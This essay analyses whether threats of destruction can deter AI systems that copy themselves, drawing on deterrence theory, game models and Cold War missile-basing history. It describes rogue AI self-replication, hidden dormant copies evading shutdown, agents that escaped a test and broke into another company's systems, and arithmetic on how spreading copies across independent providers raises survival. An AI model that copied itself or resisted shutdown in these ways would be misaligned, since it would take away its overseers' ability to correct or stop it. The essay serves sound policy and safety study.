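# Copyable and distributed AI systems and the loss of a single target for retaliation

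## What a retaliatory threat needs, and what it means to copy an AI system

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. It is best known from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from attacking for fear of nuclear retaliation. It usually assumes an adversary that can be found and hurt. That assumption is harder to make for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI system is software, and identical copies can run on many machines at once, so destroying one machine may do the system very little harm. Military planners know a related difficulty from nuclear powers, which have long hardened, hidden and scattered their missiles so that no single attack could destroy them all.

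Suppose a government warns a rival that it will destroy a certain missile base if the rival's troops cross a border. Both sides know where the base is, and the rival would be worse off without it. Now suppose the government threatens to destroy an AI system that runs in forty places unless the system stops breaking into hospital networks. If each place holds a complete copy, a strike on one leaves thirty-nine that can carry on. One strike may stop the whole system, at least for a while, if the forty places each hold a piece of a single copy. In either case, it is unclear whether the system would treat the destruction as a loss and whether the warning would reach anything able to act on it.

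### The elements of a threat

A threat of punishment needs an identified offender that understands the threat and can change course. The threatener must also have the means to reach something the offender values, and the will to use them. Much of this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates coercion from brute force. Brute force seizes, blocks or exterminates, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works only if the victim chooses to comply. Jail can be either, so a large number of prisoners is a success if the aim is to confine criminals but a failure if the aim is to frighten them.

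The same distinction between brute force and coercion applies to AI systems. Shutting down every copy would work whatever the system wanted or believed, but threatening to shut down the copies would work only if the system believed the threat and wanted to avoid the shutdown.

A retaliatory threat depends first on identifying the attacker. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), which comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, points out that punishment deters only an aggressor that thinks it might get caught. Satellites that detect launches and forensic work on nuclear material make that likely for a nuclear attack. The paper raises the possibility that AI could lead to weapons whose origins are very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks. Copying adds another complication, because knowing which model did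 something does not settle which of its copies did it. In July 2026, AI agents (models equipped with tools and left to work through a task) escaped from a test at the developer OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing two models, and about 95% of the agents involved came from one of them, according to the Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Those agents could be counted as a single offender because they ran the same model, or each could be counted separately.

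The usual answer to what an AI system could value is that almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes the standard example of a machine told to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone turns it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes part of the task. On this argument, the machine values its own survival only as a means of fetching the coffee, so losing one copy matters little to the system as long as another copy with the same goal can finish the task.

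Conitzer's own proposal turns the example round. He discusses giving an advanced AI the primary goal of being turned off, in which case a threat to destroy it would be an offer of what it wants. (He also sees a catch: such a system might first release other powerful AI systems into the world, to make sure that its shutdown had really worked.)

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that present systems have much at stake. He writes that most lack durable preferences about themselves. They have no career or professional standing to protect, and prison cannot deter them. When something goes wrong, the people and institutions around the system bear the consequences. Engineers may then retrain the model or end its deployment, but he considers this engineering feedback rather than a sanction the system feared when it acted.

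Developers could try to give an AI system something to lose, but DeBardeleben thinks this might well backfire, since a system with a strong interest in its own continuation has reason to resist shutdown or conceal its defects. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same worry about agents designed to value their own freedom. The possibility of copying makes the problem worse, because the preference for continuing to run that would make a threat of destruction effective also gives the system a reason to copy itself.

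Having the means to carry out a threat is not enough to make people believe it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling quotes a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who has the means to make himself deadly, but says he is protected only by other people's belief that he would use them. That belief may be hard to sustain when the target is a widely spread AI system, because carrying out the threat could hurt the people making the threat. *Governing AI Agents* notes that ending an agent's operation in a high-stakes setting can cause large economic losses. In the extreme case, according to Vox, killing a rogue AI (one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended) might require killing large parts of the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes shutting down electric power among his most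 drastic measures and warns that this could directly affect life-support equipment. He argues that officials would be more willing to authorise such steps if society could withstand them. That seems right, and it also means that a threat of this kind is weak until somebody has made the necessary preparations.

Last, the offender has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it. Schelling considers the assurance that the harm can be avoided as important as the threat itself, because a victim who will die whatever he does has no choice to make. A government that meant to delete a misbehaving model whatever it did next would therefore have nothing left to threaten it with. Schelling also remarks that a driver who tries to hog the road threatens damage to other drivers, and that this threat fails against "an unmanned vehicle".

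Current AI systems may resemble that vehicle in one respect. DeBardeleben points out that calls to large language models, the models behind most chatbots and agents, are often stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one exchange to the next unless developers build software to carry it. A warning given to one copy reaches only that copy until a person or a program passes it on.

Generous and colleagues go further and doubt that deterrence makes sense at all against a powerful AI outside human control. They write that deterrence relies on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have the right incentives. They give little support for this claim, and a self-preserving system does have something to lose. Their argument about replication is stronger. They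 argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once such a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. This argument concerns whether punishment can reach the AI and harm it, so it could hold even for an AI that understood every threat perfectly.

Threats between governments over AI avoid many of these puzzles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world where states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It lists the requirements as clearly communicated red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability and will to act, a large enough threat, and a target that responds to incentives as expected. These are nearly the same as Schelling's, but the threatened party is a government, whose officials can read and remember a warning.

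### Denial, survivability and second strike

Punishment is one of two ways to deter. The other is denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does. Gruetzemacher claims that his programme of hardening infrastructure would have this kind of effect, because an AI system weighing a takeover would be more uncertain whether its plan could work. Denial does not require anyone to find the copies. It deters only a system that weighs its chances, but hardened infrastructure can still block one that is not deterred.

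Strategists also distinguish counterforce attacks, which aim at an opponent's weapons, from countervalue attacks, which aim at what the opponent values, such as its cities. A state that loses a missile base still has its cities, so it still has a reason to back down to protect them. For an AI system acting on its own account, the two kinds of target may be the same machines, since the hardware it uses to do damage is also what it would be hurt by losing. Destroying half the copies to weaken the system would then also destroy half of what an opponent could threaten next.

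Survivability is the ability of a force or system to keep working after an attack meant to destroy it. Nuclear powers value it because it allows a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survived an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how the United States keeps the locations of its weapons among its closest secrets and divides its arsenal among long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. An enemy that destroyed one part would still face the others.

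A missile that survives an attack can be used to strike back, so for missiles, survival and the ability to retaliate are nearly the same. An AI system, however, might be very hard to destroy and still have no second-strike capability. If thirty-nine copies remain after an attack, the system has survived, which weakens the threat of destroying it. Whether those copies could hurt anyone in return depends on what they can reach, such as bank accounts, control systems, or people willing to act for them.

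### Weights, software and chips

A trained AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference.

The file does nothing by itself. A program has to load it and pass inputs through it, and an agent needs a further layer of software, often called a harness. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport describes a loop in which the harness asks the model what to do, carries out the action, and reports the result back to the model. As DeBardeleben also observes, whatever continuity an agent has tends to be stored in this layer, as saved notes, unfinished work and account passwords.

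If an attack destroys a machine running an AI system, a new copy can be started from the same weights stored elsewhere. That copy would lack any notes and credentials that existed only on the destroyed machine. To survive an attack in any useful sense, an AI system would need to back up these as well as its weights.

Copying a model's file takes little time and only ordinary equipment. A hypothetical but realistic model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills 200 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in about 27 minutes, and an ordinary disk can hold it. Running the model at a useful speed requires more specialized hardware, with the weights held in fast memory next to processors that can do an enormous number of multiplications for every word of output. If each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone take up three chips, and each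 conversation needs additional working memory. The chips draw power and give off heat for as long as the model runs. A running copy (one active process of a model on particular hardware) therefore has to be somewhere with the right equipment, although a dormant file can be stored almost anywhere.

Many running copies can start from the same weights, and each can usually serve multiple users at once. But when a model is too large for one machine, engineers divide a single copy across several, so that one machine runs the early stages of the calculation and passes its results to another that runs the later ones. Losing any of these machines halts that copy until a replacement loads the missing part. The number of locations is therefore little help in judging survivability unless we also know whether each location can work alone.

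Even complete copies may not be independent of one another. They can have a shared dependency, such as one provider or network they all need, through which someone could disable them together. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots among the things an advanced AI needs to operate at global scale. He thinks a subset of these could be enough for survival in one region.

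### Who holds the switch

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines an off-switch as a mechanism that can effectively shut down a system. People who say that an AI is "everywhere" and has no such switch often conflate three situations.

The most familiar case is many copies on one owner's servers. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. Because of this geographical dispersal, bombing one building would not end the service, but the company that operates the models can stop every copy. DeBardeleben recounts that in 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic briefly suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government pressured the company without having to locate a machine. The company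 had revenue and legal duties and could understand a demand, so every element of an ordinary threat was in place. The episode does not show what would happen if the model itself resisted, or if the owner were a hostile state.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, thousands of owners may run the same model. Each can switch off their own copy but no one else's, so there is no single switch for all of them. The developer cannot recall the file, and a government can do little about files released abroad, as Generous and colleagues concede for the United States. But there are still people who know they are running the model, and the law can threaten each of them in the usual way, slowly and one at a time.

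The hardest case is copies running on machines whose owners do not know about them. Criminals already run software this way in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that authorities can easily find and shut off a rogue AI that has reached only a few data centres, but that tracking down many copies on consumer hardware or a botnet could be "effectively impossible". Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures relaxed. An AI system could reach such machines by self-replication (installing a working copy of a model on another machine without human help), or a person could steal the weights and put them there.

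An owner can shut down every copy of a system only while all of them are on the owner's servers. If even one copy of the file leaves, the owner can no longer shut down the whole system, even by deleting the original. With an openly released model, many people each control their own copies and know that they have them. Someone could also unplug each machine that runs a hidden copy, but nobody has a list of those machines.

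According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple case for switching an AI off assumes that people can recognise the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A company running its own model can often meet all of these conditions. Hidden copies make the tracing fail, so a government threatening to destroy them would not know where they are.

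## The theoretical argument: how copying weakens a threat of destruction

Not knowing where the copies are is a practical problem, and better detection might solve it. The argument from copying makes a stronger claim. It holds that even an attacker who could find and destroy most of the copies would have little to threaten the system with. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A threat of destruction deters a system only if the attack would cost it something it values.
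2. Any surviving copy can carry on with whatever the system was doing.
3. So the system loses little as long as one copy survives.
4. An attacker cannot count on destroying every copy.
5. The attacker has nothing else to threaten.

If all of this is true, a threat to destroy the system has almost no deterrent effect. But a surviving copy can carry on only if it has the notes and passwords it needs as well as the model weights. Simple arithmetic helps estimate the probability that an attacker can destroy every copy. The rest of the argument depends on what the system values, and this part is the most open to doubt.

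### An illustrative model

Suppose a system runs as n complete copies, and an attack destroys each copy with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that no copy survives is then qⁿ. If q is 0.9, this probability is 90% for one copy, 35% for ten and 0.5% for fifty. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

Copying protects the system much less against a better attacker. If q is 0.99, the attack still destroys all fifty copies about 60% of the time. The system would need 459 copies to bring that probability below 1%, compared with 44 copies when q is 0.9.

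The assumption of independence matters even more. Let c be the probability that the attacker can use a shared dependency, such as a common provider or software flaw, to disable every copy at once. If that fails, the attacker has to destroy the copies one by one. The probability of losing every copy is then c + (1 − c)qⁿ, which never falls below c.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, c = 0 | Chance of losing all, c = 0.1 |
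|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 41% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10.0% |

If there is a 10% chance of a single failure that destroys all the copies, the second fifty copies add almost nothing to the system's chance of survival. The system would do better to move some copies to a different provider.

Uncertainty about the attacker has a similar effect, even if the copies share no hardware or software, because one method might find them all. Suppose a new detection method has an even chance of exposing every copy, and that if it fails, the attacker has an independent 80% chance of destroying each one. The average chance of losing any one copy is still 90%, but the chance of losing all fifty is about 50%, instead of the 0.5% it would be if the losses were independent.

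Survivors may also copy themselves again before the next attack. If each copy has a 90% chance of being destroyed in every attack, independently of the others, a standard result in probability theory shows that the survivors must multiply more than tenfold between attacks to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Otherwise they eventually die out, although this could take many attacks. How fast a system can copy itself may therefore matter as much as how many copies it starts with.

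Suppose the system assigns a loss of 100 to losing every copy and a gain of 5 to the forbidden act. Suppose also that the attack has a 50% chance of coming if the system commits the act, and no chance otherwise. The threat then deters the system as long as the attack would have more than a 10% chance of destroying every copy. If q is 0.9 and there is no shared dependency, the threat fails once the system has 22 copies. If c is 0.1, the threat still works, though only just, however many copies there are.

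More generally, the threat deters when

(d − e) × V × [c + (1 − c)qⁿ] > b

where b is the value of the act to the system, V is the loss from total destruction, d is the chance of attack if the system defies the threat, and e is the chance of attack if it complies. As n grows, the bracket shrinks towards c, so a threat against a very widely copied system depends almost entirely on finding something that all the copies share. The difference d − e represents Schelling's point about assurance: if it is zero, even a single copy has no reason to comply.

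### What the system stands to lose

The model has so far assumed that the system is satisfied if one copy survives. The best-known argument for something like this is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. He expects it to resist being unplugged, for the same reason as the coffee-fetching machine, and to break into other machines and copy itself there. Any of those copies could continue playing chess.

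But the same talk gives a reason to think that one surviving copy would not be enough to remove the threat. Omohundro expects AI systems to seek space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. A robot whose goal is to play as many games as possible could play far fewer after losing nine tenths of its machines, even if it survived on the rest.

For a system that values the amount of computing it controls, copying does not reduce the expected fractional loss. That fraction is c + (1 − c)q, which does not depend on n. When q is 0.9 and c is zero, it is 90%. Copying only makes the outcome more predictable. A system on one machine has a 10% chance of keeping everything, whereas a system spread over fifty machines will probably keep between three and seven of them. Copying therefore does not weaken the threat, at least until the survivors can replace what they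 lost. That delay might matter little to a system working on a mathematical proof with no deadline, but it would matter to one trying to win a market or a war.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) takes the idea of expendable copies furthest. Its subject is emulations, software models detailed enough to mimic a human brain. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If the inhabitants are individuals who care about themselves, each faces a 90% chance of death, and deterrence works much as it does among humans. A superorganism would rebuild its numbers with the spoils of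 war, and the loss would be no worse for it than the everyday deletion and replacement of copies.

The two societies face the same destruction and differ only in what their members value. If each copy values only its own continuation, the existence of other copies does not make destruction any less bad for it. Each still faces a 90% chance of destruction, however many copies exist. Copying would not protect anything such a system values, so fear of destruction would give it no reason to make copies.

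Shulman expects competition to favour the copies that accept deletion. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that objected would be less productive and might not earn enough to pay for their hardware. He also argues that self-concern tends to undermine itself over generations. If A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care about each other.

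Shulman cites a 2009 survey as evidence that humans could hold such views. The survey question was about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. This is weak support for the war example, as Shulman partly concedes, because the survey question was about a copy that replaces the original. Someone willing to step into the machine might still object to dying even if a twin was alive in another city.

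Emulations would begin with human fears, which other software need not have. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. The commercial part of the argument applies fairly well to them. Companies routinely start and stop copies of their models, and a model whose copies resisted would be harder to run. Developers therefore have a business reason to avoid training self-concern into their models, and a model without self-concern has little to fear from a threat of deletion.

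Self-concern could still arise by accident. Omohundro distinguishes a robot that wants to win chess games from one that wants to increase a win counter in its own memory. If each copy cared only about the counter on its own machine, destroying that machine would be a loss to it, however many other copies kept playing.

A system may also care about something that has little to do with its own machines, such as whether a particular nature reserve stays intact. A government could threaten to build a motorway through the reserve without locating a single copy of the system, just as nuclear powers can threaten an enemy's cities without finding its missiles. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests a more drastic version, in which humans might build a "dead hand" system, like the one attributed to the Soviet Union, that would destroy resources AIs want if an AI takeover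 succeeded.

In the model, the chance of destroying every copy is then replaced by the chance of destroying whatever the system cares about, which may not depend on n. But it is hard to find out what the system cares about, and a system that expected such threats would have reason to hide its goals. People may also value the same thing, in which case they would have to be willing to harm themselves. And some goals concern things that have no location to attack, such as the digits of pi.

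### Punishing and bargaining with copies

Suppose one of fifty copies of an AI system breaks into a hospital network while the other forty-nine are doing people's accounts. A government that cannot tell which copy was responsible might threaten to destroy all fifty. If the copies share a goal and want as much computing power as possible to pursue it, losing any copy hurts the one tempted to offend, so the government would not need to identify the right one.

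Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player. They argue that if copies have identical goals and can coordinate, their actions are best described as those of a single decision-maker. They do not claim to settle how to count AI systems in general, and either condition could fail. For example, hidden copies may avoid contacting one another because the traffic would reveal them.

Punishing all fifty makes much less sense if each copy cares only about itself. The offender does not mind what happens to the other forty-nine, and those copies gain no safety by behaving well. A government might do better to promise safety to any copy that reports an offender. That offer could split a group of self-concerned copies, but members of a superorganism would have little reason to accept it.

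Copies that start out identical may also become different. Shulman accepts that different experiences could change their values, and suggests that members of a superorganism might consent to deletion after a limited time so that fresh copies could replace them before their values changed. Copies of a language model that run on fixed weights can change less, though their notes and instructions will differ. Someone can also download a model and retrain it to attack hospitals. Deleting the original would not affect the version that carried out the attack, and would probably not deter it either.

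Frequent replacement makes punishment harder still. By the time investigators identify the copy that committed an offence, its operator may already have deleted it, and the replacement will remember neither the offence nor any warning. The threat of deletion would also have done little to deter the original copy, since a copy that expects to run for an hour can lose at most an hour. A threat to stop anyone from starting new copies from the same saved file might be a stronger deterrent, but only if the copies cared about their successors and the government could reach every version of the file.

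Bargaining also raises the question of whether one copy can make promises for the rest. It might sincerely promise that the system will leave hospitals alone, yet have no control over a copy on another continent. Copying could help with this problem. Shulman points out that people could test a saved emulation exhaustively, check its loyalty in staged situations, and inspect its software directly. What they learned would apply to every fresh copy from the same file. He also imagines two distrustful states enforcing a treaty with joint teams of copies, some from each side's ruling superorganism. Each team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, exchange only short public messages, and return regularly to a saved state so that it could not take secrets back to either side.

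An AI system might also bind its copies in advance. Omohundro credits Shulman with the observation that an agent can deter others by adding a taste for retribution to its own goals, one it will act on even when doing so harms itself, and then revealing the change. If the agent did this before copying itself, every copy would inherit the commitment. It could bind them to a promise of good behaviour in the same way. For either commitment, outsiders would have to be able to check that the modified agent had the goal and that every running copy came from that version. They could not check either condition for copies hidden on hijacked machines.

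Governments have some experience of adversaries with no territory to threaten. An essay from the Hoover Institution, written around 2008, accepts that direct threats are unlikely to deter terrorists who are willing to die. It proposes instead threatening financiers, passport forgers, messengers and anyone else whose complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible. The retaliation could be nonviolent, such as arrest or confiscation. The essay also argues that suicide bombers care about their political aims and personal connections, so governments can threaten things other than their lives.

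The essay argues that even so broad a threat would be credible, because few people doubt a country's will to respond to mass murder at home. It acknowledges that the policy could radicalise people who had not taken sides, but predicts that the deterrent effect would outweigh this. The idea also applies to AI systems that depend on people who knowingly rent them computers or move their money, but it does much less against copies on hijacked machines. An AI system can also start a new copy from a file, whereas a terrorist network that loses an experienced bomb-maker needs time to train another.

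### Giving AI systems something to lose

All of these threats depend on what the system already values. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems more to lose by allowing them to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their proposal concerns future AIs that have roughly human ability, can plan over long periods and have goals that differ from those of humans. It does not depend on whether such AIs are conscious.

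They begin by observing that an AI under present law can expect its owner to replace it regardless of how it behaves. A company will prefer a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% to one whose goals overlap by 40%, and it is free to delete the other whenever it likes. In the illustrative model, e is already about as high as d. Further penalties therefore deter nothing, just as a robber who already faces execution has no extra reason to spare a witness.

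They represent the conflict as a game with these payoffs, which are schematic:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

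A right not to be deleted could remedy this, but only for some payoffs. In one version of the game, where the prize for a one-sided attack is 5,000, the right lets AIs that submit to humans keep 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. If the prize is 3,999, no division of it can work, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to submit and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Humans also give something up for as long as they honour the right, so AIs would have reason to doubt that they would honour it.

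Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein value each such exchange at 3 for each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and more exchanges may follow. Property rights let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue protects it from people who would damage or rob it. Once it has wealth and future income, fines and other penalties can deter it as they deter companies. Such penalties are useful against a scattered system because a court can freeze a bank account without finding any of the copies.

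The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and remark that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only for a very patient player. With their numbers, if the player values each exchange over 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000 and attacking is the better choice. For daily exchanges, that limit is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that expected a better model to take its customers within a year or two might well discount more steeply.

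Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that, under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them, because it can then spend its time on more valuable ones. They accept that this could fail, for instance if AIs were short of the energy that humans need to survive.

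An AI able to win a war may still prefer trade if war would destroy enough resources. This is the reply to the more obvious worry that wealth would make AIs dangerous. In one example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect war to yield 40% of the original resources on average, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

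Copying complicates this example. Suppose that having many copies raised the AI's chance of winning to 80%. War would then be worth 64% of all resources to the AI and 16% to humans, so there would still be room for a deal, but humans could end up with much less. (Surviving a war is easier than winning one, so copying alone might not shift the odds that far.)

Copying could also give the AI less reason to strike first. In the original game, an AI that leaves humans alone and comes under attack gets a payoff of zero. If it had enough hidden copies to keep a payoff of 1,500 after such an attack, it would do better to wait the attack out than to fight back for 1,000. It would still gain by attacking humans who left it alone, so copying would remove only the defensive reason for war.

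Even on favourable assumptions, giving AI systems rights does not guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains stable in their final game, since neither side wants to be caught unprepared if it expects the other to strike. They think granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This gives some support to the general idea, but the merchants in those cities, unlike copyable AI systems, could not make copies of themselves that had no part in the bargain.

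An AI system with rights might keep one registered copy with a bank account and a good reputation, and let unregistered copies do the hacking. A court could fine the registered copy, much as it can hold a company responsible for its agents, but someone would first have to prove where the unregistered copies came from. That would be hard if the weights were public, because anyone could have started them.

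## Targeting calculations: hardened silos and multiple shelters

The illustrative model used an invented 90% chance of destroying each copy. For a nuclear missile in a fixed silo, planners can calculate the equivalent probability from the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of the weapons aimed at it. American strategists began this kind of work in the 1950s, when they asked how many of their bombers would survive a surprise attack.

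### Wohlstetter and the second strike

Much of the early work came from RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences planned for American bombers in the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against the intercontinental missiles they envisaged. Wohlstetter (1958) generalised the argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which became famous when *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version the following year. He rejected the common belief that war becomes unthinkable once both sides have nuclear weapons. In his view, a country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one.

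The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if they stood in shelters at ten separate places, and the shelters could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he put the chance that one would survive at about one in a million. Each shelter would face 1,000 missiles, so even if each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying it, a given bomber's chance of surviving them all would be about one in a million.

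Surviving an attack is one of six hurdles Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must also be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that may themselves be sheltered. Measures that help with one hurdle often make another harder. A submarine is hard to find, but an enemy can jam its communications or destroy the centres that send its orders. A missile made small so that crews can scatter or move it has less room for decoys.

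RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended putting relatively more effort into protecting bombers and missiles, by mobility, hardening, concealment or dispersal, than into the vehicles themselves. Wohlstetter doubted that any of these measures would be enough alone. Flying records from 1956, for example, showed that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, although many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. Some of the recorded flights carried no bombs.

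Wohlstetter compared the cost of dispersing bombers with the cost of attacking them. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft might cost $500 million over five years, while an intercontinental missile that could destroy it on the ground might cost $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one or better. Spreading the bombers over more bases would force the enemy to buy more missiles, but each new base would cost more than the extra missile. Once two bases were too far apart for one bomb to destroy both, more distance helped little, because an attacker could time its missiles to land on California and Okinawa almost together.

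### The chance of destroying one silo

A silo is an underground concrete tube with a heavy lid. Whether it survives depends mainly on how close the warhead lands. Planners describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The chance that one working warhead destroys it, called the single-shot kill probability, is

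1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of a miss is 50%, by the definition of CEP. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is four and the chance of a miss falls to about 6%. The formula holds when warheads scatter around the silo in a bell curve in every direction, with no consistent error to one side.

A warhead with a lethal radius of 300 metres and a CEP of 200 metres has a ratio of 1.5, which squares to 2.25 and gives a kill probability of 79%. If one warhead in five fails to arrive or explode, the chance of destroying the silo drops to 63%. A second warhead raises it to 86% if the two fail independently. If both travel on the same missile and the failures come from the missile, the chance is 76%, so an attacker would rather send them on different missiles.

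A bomb's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, because the energy of the blast spreads through a volume. Doubling the yield therefore increases the radius by only 26%. An attacker would have to make the bomb eight times as powerful to get the same benefit as halving the CEP.

| Warhead | Kill probability if it works | One warhead, 80% reliable | Two warheads, 80% reliable |
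|---|---|---|---|
| LR 300 m, CEP 200 m | 79% | 63% | 86% |
| Twice the yield | 92% | 73% | 93% |
| Half the CEP | 99.8% | 80% | 96% |

Hardening a silo shrinks the warhead's lethal radius. If thicker concrete reduced it from 300 metres to 150, the first warhead in the table would have a kill probability of only 32%. The attacker could restore the original kill probability by halving the CEP. The builders could add still more concrete, but no practical silo survives inside the crater, so further hardening achieves very little once warheads reliably land that close.

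Some silos in a large field can survive an attack even when each one is likely to be destroyed. With two of the original warheads aimed at each of 100 silos, about 14 silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be less than one in a million. With three of the more accurate warheads aimed at each silo, that chance rises to 44%. These figures assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. A country with good early warning might launch its missiles before then, but it would risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

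### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

American planners began looking for alternatives to fixed silos in the mid-1960s, when they could already see that more accurate missiles would eventually make silos vulnerable. The search became more urgent after the Soviet Union deployed the SS-9, which the planners believed was meant to strike American launch control centres. Later Soviet missiles were more accurate and carried several warheads each, so one missile could threaten several silos.

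On 7 September 1979, President Jimmy Carter announced a plan for basing the MX, a large new missile, that became known as a shell game. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* says the plan he finally approved would have hidden 200 missiles among some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest. Each missile would have had 23 shelters but, unlike an AI system, could have been in only one at a time. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* explained that the Soviet Union would have to aim at every shelter to attack every missile.

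This was an attempt to win the cost contest that Wohlstetter had thought unwinnable, by adding empty concrete shelters as targets instead of more bases full of bombers. Suppose any working warhead can destroy a shelter, and 80% of warheads work. An attacker who knew where the missiles were could send two warheads at each, 400 in all, and expect eight missiles to survive. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need 9,200 warheads for the same result. Sending one warhead at each shelter, 4,600 in all, would leave about 40 missiles, each designed to carry ten warheads.

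The plan depended on keeping the Soviet Union from learning which shelters were occupied, a task the Congressional Research Service (1981) called "preservation of location uncertainty". Empty and occupied shelters had to look the same to satellites, ground sensors and spies. So did trucks with and without missiles, which is why the trucks would sometimes carry a dummy of the same weight. A clue that ruled out half of the empty shelters would have left the Soviet Union with 12 candidates for each missile instead of 23. All 200 missiles depended on the same secret, because a stolen list of locations would have exposed them all at once.

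Arms control required openness about the number of missiles. The SALT II treaty, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, limited the number of missile launchers on each side, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. The United States therefore needed to show the Soviet Union that only 200 of the 4,600 shelters held missiles, without revealing which ones. The designers proposed to confine each missile to its own cluster of shelters and to build openings into the roofs. Crews could uncover the openings so that satellites could count the missiles, then close them and shuffle the missiles again.

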